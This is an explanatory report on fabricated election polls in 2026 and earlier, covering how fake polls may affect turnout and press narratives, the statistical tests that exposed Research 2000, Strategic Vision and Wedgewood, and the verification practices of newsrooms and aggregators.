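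Players voted less when the chance of winning was further from 50%. A 70% chance instead of a 50% chance lowered voting by 3.4 points (95% range 1.8 to 5.1), and a 90% chance lowered it by 6.9 points. The expected vote share had no detectable effect.

That last result offers only limited reassurance about polls, because the experiment measured the effect of vote share poorly. The vote shares it showed ranged only from 40% to 60%. The estimated effect of one point of vote share was nearly as large as that of one point in the chance of winning. If the two estimates are on the same scale, showing a team at 60% lowered voting by about 1 point, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 2.

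Lower turnout also doesn't necessarily change who wins. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between the team that was ahead and the one behind. If both sides stay home equally, fewer people vote but neither candidate gains. The paper's argument that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 therefore depends on Democrats having been affected more. There is some evidence for this, because forecasts appeared mostly in outlets with liberal audiences and more than 30% of Democrats expected an easy win.

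Survey data suggest a smaller effect than the game does. Turnout is about 2.5% lower among people who expect an easy win than among those who expect a close race. If 30% of Democrats expected an easy win, Democratic turnout would fall by less than 1%. Even that might matter, since Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points. But people who expect an easy win may differ from other voters in ways that forecasts didn't cause. *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”* says that the research can't establish whether forecasts were decisive in 2016.

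Evidence from real elections is mixed. A study reviewed by Westwood and colleagues found that turnout in French overseas territories was 12 points lower when they voted after exit polls had come out. Exit polls nearly reveal the result, so this is probably close to the largest effect any poll could have. In field experiments in the United States, people who heard by phone that a race was close became more likely to vote, but postcards with a similar message made no difference. People may throw such postcards away unread, and they may pay little more attention to a single poll.

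Bandwagon effects are harder to demonstrate. The first experiment shows that a number can change how well people expect a candidate to do, but it doesn't show that this changes anyone's vote. The link is most plausible in a primary with several candidates, where people may abandon a favorite who seems to have no chance. A 9% result for McMorrow could lead her supporters to vote for El-Sayed or Stevens without changing their opinion of her.

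An effect too small for these experiments to detect could still decide a close race. Crowley beat Hong by half a point. Each voter who switches between them changes the margin by two votes, so about one in 160 Crowley voters switching to Hong would have been enough to reverse the result. A game with a thousand players is too small to rule out an effect of that size.

### Press narratives and the Wisconsin confound

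The usual comparison is the "red wave" of 2022. Before that year's midterm elections, many commentators predicted large Republican gains, and Republican-aligned firms published many polls that supported the prediction. Democrats kept the Senate, and Republicans won only a narrow majority in the House. Critics said partisan polls had flooded the polling averages and misled the press.

The criticism has some merit, but those polls can't explain the whole narrative. The president's party nearly always loses seats in a midterm, and Joe Biden was unpopular, so journalists had reasons to expect Republican gains even without the partisan polls. No one has shown that the firms did anything worse than slant their results. The 2022 election is therefore a precedent for partisan numbers contributing to a mistaken story, but not for fabrication.

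In 2026 the press narratives were again wrong, and again they came mostly from genuine polls. On primary day in Michigan, Stevens had just voted when reporters asked her how El-Sayed had built such a large lead. She lost by one point. In Wisconsin the polls gave Hong's nomination what the Times called an air of inevitability. On the morning of the primary, Polymarket gave Crowley a 3.6% chance of winning.

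Median's fake poll reinforced the consensus that Hong was the favorite, as Axios noted, but genuine polls had already created it.

| Poll | When published | Hong | Crowley | Hong's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marquette Law School | About two weeks before the vote | 38% | 7% | 31 points |
| State Navigate | About a week after Marquette's | 44% | 22% | 22 points |
| Median (invented) | August 9 at the earliest | | | 23 points |
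| Result | August 11 | Just over 39% | Nearly 40% | Lost by half a point |

Le Mahieu writes in *Mysterious Group Admits To Faking Polls* that numerous other polls also had Hong more than 20 points ahead. Anyone who checked Median's figure against other polls would have found it ordinary, which is normally a good reason to believe a poll. The figures may have agreed because Median's creator looked at the real polls before making up a number.

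The same agreement limits how much the fake could have changed. If k polls have an average lead of a, adding a fake poll with a lead of f changes the average by

(f − a)/(k + 1)

The Marquette and State Navigate polls showed Hong ahead by an average of 26.5 points. Adding Median's 23 would have lowered that average by 3.5/3, or about 1.2 points. In a race with no other polls, the fake would be the entire average. When there are other polls, a fake number further from their consensus would move the average more, but people would be less likely to believe it.

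The timing also makes a large effect in Wisconsin less likely. Median's first public post came two days before the primary. Barnes had left the race nearly two weeks earlier, so the fake had nothing to do with his decision. Peoples and colleagues report that the fake drew little reaction.

Wedgewood's early-July poll is more likely to have contributed to Hong's rise in genuine polls, because it had her at 30% when legitimate polls gave her far less. An invented surge can in principle become real if it brings a candidate attention and money, and these bring her support. But Hong may have been gaining support anyway, so her rise doesn't show that Wedgewood contributed to it.

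The genuine polls were wrong for reasons unrelated to fabrication. Murphy quotes the analyst G. Elliott Morris, who found that voters were older and more moderate than pollsters had assumed, and that many had moved to Crowley late. Morris also found that the older moderates who answered polls liked Hong more than the older moderates who voted. Marquette's pollster, Charles Franklin, notes that his 38% for Hong was almost exactly right. The error was in Crowley's 7%, measured before his support had consolidated. Some of the change was probably real, since Barnes's supporters had to choose someone else.

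A large false lead could also have hurt Hong. Westwood and colleagues' game suggests that some of her supporters might have stayed home because they thought she had already won. But Crowley's supporters had just as much reason to think their votes wouldn't matter. We can't say which candidate the polls helped without knowing which group they discouraged more.

### Distrust of real polls

Exposing a fake can also do harm if people then stop believing sound polls. AAPOR said that Median's fabrication undermined legitimate polling, and Greene (2026), in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates*, wrote that Wedgewood's confession had shaken trust in polling. McMorrow told her followers "don't trust the polls". These fears are reasonable, but none of the three measured how much trust people lost.

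Any loss of trust in polls would be hard to measure. The Michigan and Wisconsin polls missed badly within about two weeks of Median's confession, so a fall in trust that August could have come from the misses or the confession. The Washington Examiner's *How fake polling could upend the midterm elections* points out that the two kinds of news supported each other for people who already suspected pollsters of making up results to help their favorites. Shannon Hunt-Scott, a major Democratic donor, was talking about the honest misses when she told the Times that she doubted whether polls could still guide donors at all. A survey about trust in polls would also miss many of the people who trust them least, because they are probably the least willing to answer it.

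Lost trust could make real polls less accurate. A Democratic pollster told Campaigns & Elections that voters who see a big miss may decide not to take part. If everyone became equally reluctant, polls would cost more, but the results would shift only if one side became more reluctant than the other. Suppose two candidates are tied and a tenth of one candidate's supporters stop answering. The poll would then reach 45 of that candidate's supporters for every 50 of the rival's, and would show the rival ahead by about 5 points. Weighting by party would correct part of this, but it wouldn't help if the people who stopped answering differed from the rest of their party.

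Politicians can also call polls they dislike "fake". MIRS reported that during the Michigan primary, McMorrow's spokesperson called a poll that had Stevens in a strong position "a fake poll" from "a shady MAGA group". The spokesperson seems to have meant that it was biased. Now that two firms have admitted to inventing results, the same accusation is easier to believe, even when the poll is sound.

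Corrections help only some of the people who saw the false figures. Shmilovitz (2026) reports in *‘It killed us’* that the New York Times removed 15 Wedgewood polls from its tracker and Decision Desk HQ removed 17 from its lists and averages. The Times also added an editor's note explaining how it had checked the firm. These changes corrected the averages, but McMorrow had already been out of the race for more than three months.

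## Finding fabrication in the data

Wedgewood published invented polls for four months before anyone exposed it. Analysts can sometimes catch a fabricated poll from the published percentages alone, because random sampling produces a predictable amount of noise and made-up numbers tend to have too much or too little.

Suppose a pollster interviews 600 people every week and a candidate's true support stays at 50%. The standard error, which is the margin of error before multiplying by 1.96, is √(0.5 × 0.5/600), or about 2.0 points. The week-to-week change includes the chance errors of both polls, so it is typically √2 times as large, or about 2.9 points, even though support hasn't changed.

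A tracking poll that barely moves is therefore suspect. If the pollster publishes whole numbers, ten such polls would all fall within a 2-point range, such as 49% to 51%, only about one time in 300. But a steady result can have honest causes. Some pollsters publish a rolling average, in which consecutive results share most of their interviews. Others weight their samples by how people voted last time, which removes much of the noise. An analyst has to know how the pollster produced the numbers before calling them too smooth.

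### Research 2000

For a year and a half, the blog Daily Kos published a weekly national poll it had commissioned from Research 2000. In 2010 Mark Grebner, a political consultant, noticed anomalies in the firm's reports and contacted Michael Weissman, a retired physicist, as Weissman (2014) recalled in the summary of a later talk. Grebner wrote an analysis with Michael and Jonathan Weissman. Markos Moulitsas, who runs Daily Kos, wrote there that he had offered to publish it if they documented every claim, had disinterested experts review it, and gave Research 2000 a chance to respond. The analysis appeared on June 29.

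The first anomaly was in the separate results for men and women. The analysis on Daily Kos includes these figures from June 3, 2010:

| Politician | Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Favorable | 43% | 59% |
| | Unfavorable | 54% | 34% |
| | Undecided | 3% | 7% |
| Nancy Pelosi | Favorable | 22% | 52% |
| | Unfavorable | 66% | 38% |
| | Undecided | 12% | 10% |

In every row, the percentages for men and women are either both odd or both even. Even if men and women have similar opinions, whether a rounded percentage is odd or even depends on exactly who answered, so the two figures should match in this way only about half the time.

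Six matching rows are too few to prove fabrication. Each politician's three answers add up to 100, so if two match, the third has to match as well. That leaves four independent matches, which have a 1 in 16 chance of happening by accident. With 20 independent pairs, the chance that all 20 match is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Research 2000's reports had 776 matches in 778 pairs, according to Research Live (2010). Techdirt's *Faux Randomness Strikes Again* quotes the analysts' calculation that coin flips would give a result that extreme less than once in 10²²⁸ attempts.

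Someone making up the numbers could easily produce this pattern. To put Obama at 51% overall, assuming equal numbers of men and women, they might subtract 8 points for men and add 8 for women, which gives the 43% and 59% in the first row. Because they add and subtract the same whole number, the two results are always both odd or both even.

The second anomaly was that results for separate groups followed each other too closely. If a pollster interviews 600 men and 600 women a week, each group's figure has its own chance error. The gap between the two figures should therefore vary by about 2.9 points around its true value, even when neither group's opinion changes. The gaps between Research 2000's groups varied far less than they should have, given its sample sizes.

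The third anomaly was that the results far too rarely stayed the same from one week to the next. In polls of 600, an unchanged result should come up about 14% of the time, more often than any particular rise or fall. People who try to make up a random sequence tend to avoid repeats, which is why Grebner and the Weissmans considered this test especially valuable.

Moulitsas called the weekly poll "likely bunk", and a post on a physics mailing list, *case study*, shared the passage as a lesson in detecting bogus data. He wrote that Research 2000 had defrauded Daily Kos, and the blog sued. The complaint put the amount at more than $75,000, but that is the minimum for many federal cases and so a poor guide to the size of the loss. Research 2000 denied the accusation and, according to the Iowa political blog Bleeding Heartland, sent a cease-and-desist letter to FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's polling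 site. In Gallup's *Daily Kos/Research 2000 Polling Controversy*, Frank Newport, then president of AAPOR, cautioned that outsiders had little information beyond one side's allegations and the other's brief denial.

The statistics rule out ordinary polling, but they don't show what the firm did instead. Someone could have interviewed real people and then made up or reworked the breakdowns. Moulitsas didn't know whether some or all of the data were invented. Walter Mebane, a political scientist who specializes in detecting election fraud, found the evidence "convincing" but thought it unclear whether the polls were fraudulent. Traugott later stated that the firm conducted no interviews, which may well be right, but these three tests can't establish it.

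### Strategic Vision

A year earlier, Silver had accused another American firm, Strategic Vision, of inventing results. He collected thousands of percentages from five years of its polls and counted how often each last digit appeared, because people who make up numbers tend to prefer some digits. Slashdot's *Math Indicates Pollster Is Forging Results* quotes his conclusion that the distribution was "not close to random". Strategic Vision responded to Silver by calling its lawyer. AAPOR had already reprimanded the firm for failing to disclose its methods, although the firm said that it had complied.

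Silver was more careful than some headline writers. The pattern suggested fraud, perhaps strongly, but he wrote that this and related properties "certainly do not prove it", as quoted in *Statistical analysis suggests possible fraud in polling data* (2009).

His test assumed that each last digit should appear about equally often, which is reasonable for large vote counts because the last digit has almost nothing to do with a candidate's popularity. Earlier in 2009, a post now on the political science site Good Authority used the same assumption to argue that someone had manipulated Iran's presidential election, since too many of the provincial results ended in 7 and too few in 5.

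Critics objected that genuine poll percentages can have uneven last digits because they often fall in a narrow range. Suppose a firm mainly polls close races, and its leading candidates average 48%, with individual results typically about 3 points away from that average. Around 13% of the results will end in 8 and only 7% in 3, even though none were invented.

Weissman and his collaborators answered this objection with Fourier analysis, which breaks a curve into waves of different lengths. If a pollster's last digits are uneven, a chart of how often it reports each percentage from 0 to 100 contains waves that repeat every 10 points, every 5 points, or at shorter intervals. The choice of races can create such waves, but random sampling blurs them, because each published result is a few points off the true share.

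An analyst can calculate the amount of blurring from the sample size. In polls of 600 people, sampling leaves about 44% of the height of a 10-point wave but only 4% of a 5-point wave. A real pollster might therefore have too many results ending in 8 because of the races it chose, but it would have great difficulty producing a strong excess of both 3s and 8s, which requires a 5-point wave. Weissman reports that Strategic Vision's results were still "weird" without the assumption that all digits are equally common. This finding is stronger than the original count because it doesn't depend on knowing how close the races were.

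### Median's margin of error

A simpler check is to compare a poll's stated margin of error with its sample size. Median's Los Angeles release reports 560 voters and a 4.1-point margin. It passes, because a margin that rounds to 4.1 fits a simple random sample of 558 to 585 people. Mediaite describes the sample as "just over 500", which seems to be a loose description of the 560. A sample of 510 would fail the check, because its margin would be 4.3 points.

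A mismatch wouldn't necessarily mean a poll was fake either. Marquette Law School (2024) reported the same 4.1-point margin for a real poll of 1,005 people. Weighting made the variance 1.8 times as large as in an unweighted sample (a design effect of 1.8), so the 1,005 interviews were about as precise as 558 unweighted ones.

Median's figures allow for almost no design effect, although a real poll of Los Angeles voters would probably need substantial weighting. This is weak evidence of fabrication, because many real pollsters also calculate the margin from the sample size alone. The check is more useful when the stated margin is too small for the sample. A poll of 300 people can't normally have a margin of 4 points, since the formula gives 5.7 before any weighting. Even then, the pollster may just have made a mistake.

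### Wedgewood's data file

Analysts had much more data to examine in Wedgewood's case because the firm sent FiftyPlusOne a file of individual responses. The file was for a poll of Mississippi's Senate race, supposedly conducted from October 12 to 14, 2026, which showed the Republican, Cindy Hyde-Smith, only 4 points ahead of Scott Colom. Radcliffe and colleagues were already wary of the poll because its close result seemed conveniently timed. Wedgewood had released it hours after a prominent election forecaster moved the race from "Safe Republican" to "Likely Republican".

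Wedgewood's unweighted sample looked too representative. It was 67% white and 31% Black, not far from the analysts' rough estimate of 60% and 37% for the state. Its design effect was only 1.18, compared with 2.4 among confirmed voters in a large academic survey in 2024. Quotas could have explained this, but Wedgewood said it hadn't used any, according to *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business* (Clement, 2026).

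Wedgewood said it had used Pollfish, a company that finds people to take surveys through apps and websites. To see what a real data file looked like, FiftyPlusOne paid Pollfish $900 for 600 interviews in Mississippi with the same questionnaire. In its sample, white and Black respondents each made up 48%. The white share differed from Wedgewood's by 19 points, more than six times what chance would typically produce. Two real samples could still differ this much if Pollfish recruited people differently for each, so the difference was suspicious but didn't prove fabrication.

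The best evidence came from two columns of identification numbers that most analysts would ignore. In one column, which identifies the person taking the survey, the numbers in FiftyPlusOne's file had nine or ten digits, and about half began with a hyphen. All 511 in Wedgewood's file had nine digits and no hyphen. EconoTimes' *Fake Poll Case Raises Questions About U.S. Poll Trackers* (2026) reports FiftyPlusOne's estimate that, under its assumptions, this would happen by chance less than once in 10¹⁷⁰ times. Considering the hyphens alone, if each number has an even chance of beginning with one, the chance that none of the 511 does is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁴.

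The other column gives each interview's ID number. Pollfish seems to number all its interviews in sequence, so someone who finishes later should have a higher number. The numbers followed the completion times almost perfectly in FiftyPlusOne's file but had no connection to the completion times in Wedgewood's.

These odds assume that Pollfish always numbers people and interviews this way. If it had used another format for some customers, Wedgewood's file could have been genuine. FiftyPlusOne therefore asked Pollfish, which confirmed the expected numbering, and checked Pollfish data from another pollster, which matched FiftyPlusOne's own. Those two checks matter more than whether the exponent is 154 or 170. Wedgewood's confession then removed any remaining doubt about the Mississippi file.

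None of the decisive evidence came from the supposed voters' answers. Wedgewood insists that its Nebraska poll was real. A similar check might settle the question if the data ever become available and the company that supplied the respondents still has its records.

### What software can fake

The tests used on Research 2000 and Strategic Vision work against people who invent percentages by hand. If someone instead has a computer draw answers at random from a realistic distribution, the results will vary by the right amount from week to week, paired percentages will both be odd or both be even about half the time, and some results will repeat. Weissman ended his summary by saying that other bogus pollsters might be hiding their results with "a random binary generator (cost $0.01)", presumably a penny.

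Fabricating data doesn't require a language model, since spreadsheets have been able to draw random numbers for decades. A language model may even produce less convincing data if it writes the figures itself. In the fake corneal transplant trial that Giannaccare's group made with GPT-4, too many of the patients' ages ended in 7 or 8.

These tests are also unlikely to reveal changes to real answers, like those the Public Sentiment Institute made in Florida. The remaining answers, the identification numbers and the completion times would be genuine, so an analyst would probably need the original responses from the survey platform to detect the changes.

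Individual responses still give analysts more to test than a few published percentages. Analysts can look for duplicates, which may appear when someone pads a file by copying rows. But six yes-or-no questions have only 64 possible sets of answers, so a real sample of 500 must contain many duplicates. Identical answers to 80 varied questions are much harder to explain by chance. Even then, the pollster may be the victim, since some people take the same paid survey more than once.

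Links between answers are harder to fake than totals. A program might produce the right number of Republicans and the right number of people who approve of Donald Trump, but if it draws the two separately, Democrats will approve of him as often as Republicans do. Simulated respondents tend to have subtler faults. In some age groups, nearly all of Westwood's AI agents owned homes, and in others none did. An analyst can compare the links between answers with those in a real survey on the same subject. But a forger who starts from a real survey file and changes only a few columns will keep most of the links.

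Outside records are the most promising check because the forger usually can't see or change them. Wedgewood's file failed this check because Pollfish numbers its interviews in a pattern Wedgewood apparently didn't know about. A forger who had bought one cheap survey could have noticed the pattern and copied it, but Pollfish would still have had no record of the interviews. An analyst can also compare a sample supposedly drawn from a voter list with the list itself, although Mercer found voter-file matching a poor way to remove bogus respondents from opt-in surveys.

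### False alarms

An unusual pattern is weaker evidence of fabrication if someone searched many pollsters to find it. Suppose an analyst tests 300 firms, two of which are fake, with a test that catches every fake and wrongly flags 1% of honest firms. The test will flag about five firms, and about three of them will be honest.

*Numerical oddities in polling* (2009) raises this objection to the case against Strategic Vision and revises the odds of the firm's digit pattern from 1 in 83 million to 1 in 100. The reasoning is sound in principle, but allowing for 50 pollsters can make a coincidence at most 50 times as likely, or about 1 in 1.7 million, so nearly all of the change must come from other assumptions. For Research 2000, the number of pollsters hardly matters, because no realistic number would make odds of 1 in 10²²⁸ unremarkable.

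Small samples are a bigger problem. Iran's 2009 election had four candidates and about 30 provinces, which gives only about 120 last digits. Each digit should appear about 12 times, give or take 3, but with ten digits, it isn't rare for one to be off by about 6. The Iranian figures may have been manipulated, but 120 digits are much weaker evidence than Silver's thousands of percentages.

More complicated methods can also raise false alarms, which are harder for outsiders to judge. Mebane, who was careful about Research 2000, later applied a statistical model of election fraud to votes in Pennsylvania. An activist group promoted his findings as its profile grew, and one critic compared giving the group the analysis to "handing someone a stick of dynamite". The news organization Votebeat asked ten experts in elections and statistics about the model, and all ten doubted that it could accurately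 detect fraud in US elections (Spotlight PA, 2026).

Poor-quality data can also look fabricated. If the Kid Rock poll of 2017 was raw output from a cheap Google survey, as Harry Enten guessed, its numbers might look strange in any of these tests even though real people had answered. Half the respondents in the $900 Mississippi sample were Black, while the analysts' own estimate for the state was 37%. A reader who saw only those figures might have picked that sample as the fake and Wedgewood's tidier one as real.

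The evidence about SoCal Strategies, the firm associated with Wedgewood, is still incomplete. Radcliffe and colleagues stopped collecting its polls in October 2026, after several sources made credible claims of wrongdoing and basic facts about the business could not be verified. They removed two surveys whose authenticity was disputed and kept the others, most of them from before May.

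## How newsrooms and aggregators vet numbers, and what the law adds

Newsrooms rarely have a data file like Wedgewood's to examine. Most decide whether to use a poll by asking how the pollster conducted it. Emily Swanson, who directs political polling for the Associated Press (AP), asked at an event summarized in the National Press Foundation's *As Communications Technology Changes and Partisanship Increases, Pollsters Adapt* (2021), "If you don't know anything about a source, should you trust it?"

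### The usual checks

A reporter first needs to know who ran the poll and who paid for it. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June, pollsters are to name who conducted the research, who sponsored it, and the original source of the money if different. ABC News also wants the name of the company that did the fieldwork (the interviewing), according to Langer's *ABC News' polling methodology and standards* (2025). Pollsters often hire another company for this, and that company may be able to confirm that the interviews took place.

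Organizations differ on what to do about a hidden sponsor. The European Survey Research Association's *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media* (2026) advises journalists never to publish a poll that names neither its client nor the agency that collected the data. The AP requires a source with no stake in the result, according to the Stylebook rules that the American Press Institute reproduces. FiftyPlusOne is more lenient and still lists some pollsters who leave out their sponsors, provided they answer its questions, but it marks all their polls as partisan.

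Campaign spending records are a free way to look for a hidden client, and they exposed the payments from James Fishback's campaign in Florida. But they don't always show who paid for a poll. In July 2026 Patriot Polling openly released a poll it had conducted for another Florida candidate, Keith Gross, but FiftyPlusOne found no payment to the firm in Gross's filings. The money may have gone through a consultant, or the campaign may not have reported it yet.

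Newsrooms next check how the pollster chose and contacted people. The European association tells journalists to ask who could have been in the sample, how the pollster selected people, how many it invited, and how many took part. If the pollster won't answer all four questions, the association advises against reporting the results. The AP generally expects a random sample. ABC requires one in nearly all cases and rejects polls that rely only on opt-in volunteers.

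ABC's rule would have kept out Wedgewood's Mississippi poll because the firm said it had used Pollfish, an opt-in supplier. That reason is unrelated to fraud, and the rule would have kept out an honest Pollfish survey too. A forger who knew the rule could have claimed to use a random sample, which is no harder to invent.

Question wording can affect results even when the sample is good. AAPOR's code calls for pollsters to disclose the exact questions and answer options, and anything before them that might have influenced people. The European association notes, for example, that a question beginning "Many people believe that too many migrants are coming" tends to produce more agreement than a neutral one. It also notes that a new party gets less support when a poll groups it under "Other" instead of listing it by name.

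AAPOR asks pollsters to say whether they weighted their data and, if so, which characteristics they adjusted for and where the population figures came from. Pollsters who used an opt-in sample should give a margin of error only if they also describe in detail the model behind it.

Finally, a reporter can contact the pollster. Mark Baldassare, survey director at the Public Policy Institute of California, told CalMatters that journalists in doubt should call and make sure he is "a real person". The AP's rules forbid reporting on a survey if the pollster or sponsor refuses to provide the information needed to judge it. FiftyPlusOne doesn't use data from firms that don't reply to questions about their methods.

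AAPOR's timetable is less helpful to a reporter on deadline. Pollsters should publish the main facts with the results, but they have 30 days to answer requests for some further details, such as how they manage a panel. Median appeared and disappeared in about two weeks, well within that period.

Another AP rule limits the damage if a fake gets through. A poll that previews an election result, however good, must never be the lead, the headline or the only subject of a story. Under that rule, a poll showing Karen Bass 12 points ahead couldn't have been a story by itself.

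### Why Median failed and Wedgewood passed

Median named nobody and didn't reply to questions. Will Davis, director of election data analytics at The New York Times, told Peoples and colleagues that the paper left the firm out because its release lacked basic information about the people and methods behind the poll. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne noticed that the Wisconsin methodology statement didn't say where the firm had got its list of voters, or which company had interviewed part of the sample. Both details were worth checking because a pollster who had bought a list and hired a company could have provided them in one line.

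Wedgewood answered the same kinds of questions, and FiftyPlusOne confirmed that Jack Sims, one of the two people the firm named, had worked in polling. But checking Sims's career couldn't show that he was writing the emails or that the firm had interviewed anyone.

Disclosure doesn't prove that a poll took place, because a firm can describe a poll it never conducted. In its guidance for the previous presidential election, AAPOR (2024) called transparency about methods "the single best indicator" of an organization trying to do high-quality research. This is sensible advice for comparing real pollsters, since careful work costs money and those who cut corners have something to hide. But a fabricator can claim any method without paying for it, so the methodology statement for a fabricated poll can describe better methods than an honest pollster can afford.

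In its statement on Median, AAPOR recommended asking about methodology but acknowledged that phony pollsters "can be difficult to identify." It told journalists to be especially careful with novel or unexpected results. AAPOR also states in its code that it doesn't certify anyone's competence, so a firm's promise to follow the code doesn't mean that AAPOR has vouched for the firm.

Radcliffe told Peoples and colleagues in August that "this is an industry built on trust" and that she had to trust people to answer her questions in good faith. The same week, FiftyPlusOne, which had already accepted Wedgewood as real, wrote that pollsters didn't have to be accurate, but that "firms do have to be able to convince us that they are real".

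RealClearPolitics didn't list Wedgewood. Its director of polling aggregation, Kavon Nikrad, told Clement that the firm had no track record, no staff directory, no social media history, and a website that looked like a placeholder. These checks kept out a fake that two more inquisitive organizations had accepted, but they would also keep out an honest new pollster. A better-looking website would have removed one of Nikrad's objections, and Rahil Prakash used AI to build Median's.

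A public staff list is a more useful requirement, because former colleagues and employers can see it and object if it is false. Wedgewood gave staff names to aggregators but did not list them on its website. Clement found that pollsters whose websites named no staff, including Wedgewood, accounted for 14% of the polls the Times tracked on national support for Congress and on competitive Senate races. After Clement raised the issue, one of these firms, Quantus Insights, posted the names and photographs of five people.

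### Stronger proof that interviews took place

Since Wedgewood's confession, FiftyPlusOne has said it intends to meet pollsters in person or by video and may review their individual responses, citing AI-made paperwork as one reason. When Clement asked the Times what it might change, the paper cited its editor's note about Wedgewood and didn't answer directly.

The table compares these checks with some others an aggregator could use. The only actual price in it is the $900 that FiftyPlusOne paid for its own poll in Mississippi. The rest are rough judgments.

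| Check | Cost | How a dishonest firm could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Video call or meeting | An hour or two | Lie in person |
| Invoice for the interviews | Almost nothing | Forge the invoice |
| Confirmation from the company that did the interviews | A few emails | Buy real interviews and change the answers |
| Data file sent directly by that company | A day or so of an analyst's time | Set up a fake company, or have help inside a real one |
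| Calling respondents back | Staff time, and some loss of privacy | Change only a few answers |
| Repeating the poll | $900 for 600 interviews | Invent a plausible result |
| Waiting period for new firms | No money, but months of lost polls | Wait, and copy other pollsters |

A video call could have shown whether the person writing to FiftyPlusOne was really Sims, but someone willing to lie by email for four months could presumably also lie on camera. Invoices are weak evidence by themselves because software can produce a convincing one in seconds. They become useful if the aggregator contacts the company named on the invoice, using contact details it found independently.

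That company may not be free to discuss its customers. AAPOR's code, for example, requires researchers to keep a client's proprietary information confidential unless the client agrees to release it. An aggregator could therefore ask every new pollster for written permission to check only the dates, the number of interviews and the questions with its supplier. This would probably have exposed Wedgewood in June, since an honest supplier would have had no record of the job.

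It wouldn't have caught the Public Sentiment Institute, which interviewed real people in Florida and then reassigned some of their votes. To catch that, the aggregator would need to get the original answers directly from the supplier, so that the pollster couldn't edit them first. Pollsters who make their own phone calls have no supplier, but they could show records from their phone company or survey software.

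Calling people back tests both whether an interview happened and whether the pollster recorded it correctly. Suppose a fraction f of the interviews are false and a checker reaches k respondents at random. The chance that the checker misses every false one is

(1 − f)ᵏ

If the whole poll is invented, the first person called back who answers honestly will expose it. If the pollster changed 5% of the answers, 20 callbacks would miss every changed answer about 36% of the time, and it would take around 60 callbacks to reduce that chance to 5%. One mismatch proves little, because people change their minds or misremember what they said. The checker also has to be the one who chooses whom to call, because a fabricator could supply the phone numbers of friends.

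AAPOR's code mentions callbacks to respondents as one way to check interviews. It directs pollsters to disclose what checks they made, but it doesn't require callbacks. The code also forbids pollsters from revealing who their respondents are without permission, so the supplier or an outside contractor might have to make the calls.

Repeating a poll can fail to expose invented numbers. FiftyPlusOne's survey had 600 respondents and Wedgewood's file had 511. Even if both had been simple random samples, a candidate's share could easily have differed by 6 points through chance alone, so the comparison would not expose an invented figure within 6 points of the truth. In Mississippi, the repeat survey was most useful because it showed what Pollfish's identification numbers look like. Repeating all of the roughly 15 Wedgewood polls that the Times listed would have cost about $13,500 at the same price,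 but a large newsroom could afford to repeat one poll from each new firm.

AAPOR also expects pollsters to share their datasets on request, with identifying details removed, but allows them to wait up to a year after publishing the results, which is usually too late for an election poll. Aggregators could ask for a private copy on the day of release. A forger could generate a file that quickly, but could not then alter it when questioned. If the firm later confessed to faking some polls, analysts could test all of them, including any it still claimed were real.

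A full audit would combine several of these checks, with an outside examiner looking at contracts, payments and original responses. AAPOR can already approve a formal investigation of an alleged violation, and under its code pollsters should then provide enough detail for a fellow researcher to evaluate the study. But this depends on someone first suspecting a violation and on the pollster caring about AAPOR's opinion, and an invented firm can disappear instead of responding.

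The main objection to stricter rules is that they would shut out small, honest pollsters. Radcliffe and colleagues noted that it isn't unusual for new pollsters to pay for their own first surveys. If aggregators ignored a firm's first five polls, at $900 each, the founder would have to spend $4,500 on interviews alone before anyone counted them, and by then the polls would be out of date. Voters would also lose information about local races, where an unknown firm may be the only one polling.

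A waiting period wouldn't stop a patient fabricator either. Wedgewood could have published for months and built a decent record by staying close to the average of other polls. Research 2000 had been polling for Daily Kos for a year and a half when the case against it appeared.

The objection is much weaker against asking a supplier for confirmation. A one-person firm that buys interviews from Pollfish can give Pollfish permission to confirm this as easily as a large firm can, and the aggregator can ask in an afternoon. Of these checks, it is probably the most useful for the effort involved. Aggregators could list new firms as unverified and leave them out of averages until the supplier replies, much as FiftyPlusOne already labels some polls partisan instead of removing them.

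### Simulated respondents and betting odds

Under AAPOR's amended code, the words "poll" and "survey" imply human respondents and shouldn't describe data created through AI. If a study mixes people with simulated respondents, the pollster must make clear that not all the participants were human, state how many were, and explain how the other answers were generated. Pollsters who use AI to collect or process data must also state what the AI did and how people checked its work.

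Heartland Forward's release in March, which called Aaru's simulation a "poll", would have broken these rules. But the code has no legal force, and a company selling simulations can ignore it. AAPOR says it expects all opinion researchers to follow the code, but only its members promise to.

Aggregators have more power here because they can leave simulations out, as FiftyPlusOne said it would in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). This seems right for an average of public opinion, even if some simulations predict elections well. A simulation may already draw on published polls, so adding it to an average could count the same interviews twice.

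Rules for betting odds are less developed. Vincent argues that showing odds and polls as if they were interchangeable is a category error. Viewers who see 60% on screen may read it as a share of the vote, when it is a price set by people with money at stake. A person who bets $10,000 also has far more influence on that price than one who bets $10. Vincent cites research on 1.72 million accounts which found that about 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the right level. The odds can still be accurate, but they don't measure public opinion.

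Prediction market odds would fail the AP's test for polls, since every trader has a stake in the outcome. A newsroom that takes money from a prediction market also has a reason to present that market's prices favorably. A separate problem is that a reporter who knows what tomorrow's story will say could profit by betting on it. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, has addressed this by barring its journalists from using prediction markets.

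A useful label for odds would show the price, the time of the last trade at that price, and how much money it would take to move it. This would give readers something like a margin of error, though without a standard formula.

### How corrections reach people

AAPOR's code says researchers who publish an error should correct it in a forum as similar as possible to the original, and make a good-faith effort to tell everyone who received the false information. They should also correct any distortion of their findings by clients. An honest pollster who had posted a faulty poll on social media would therefore post a correction from the same account and write to the aggregators and reporters who used the poll.

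Fabricators have little reason to do any of this. Wedgewood deleted even its confession. Median withdrew its polls only on its own website, but most people had seen the Los Angeles figures somewhere else. Bass's campaign deleted its post about the poll, which kept new readers from finding the post but didn't alert those who had already seen it.

Whoever repeated the number then has to correct it. A news outlet has to change the original article, say plainly that the poll was invented, and post the correction wherever it promoted the story. If another outlet copied the article, someone has to tell that outlet too, or the false figure can spread again from there.

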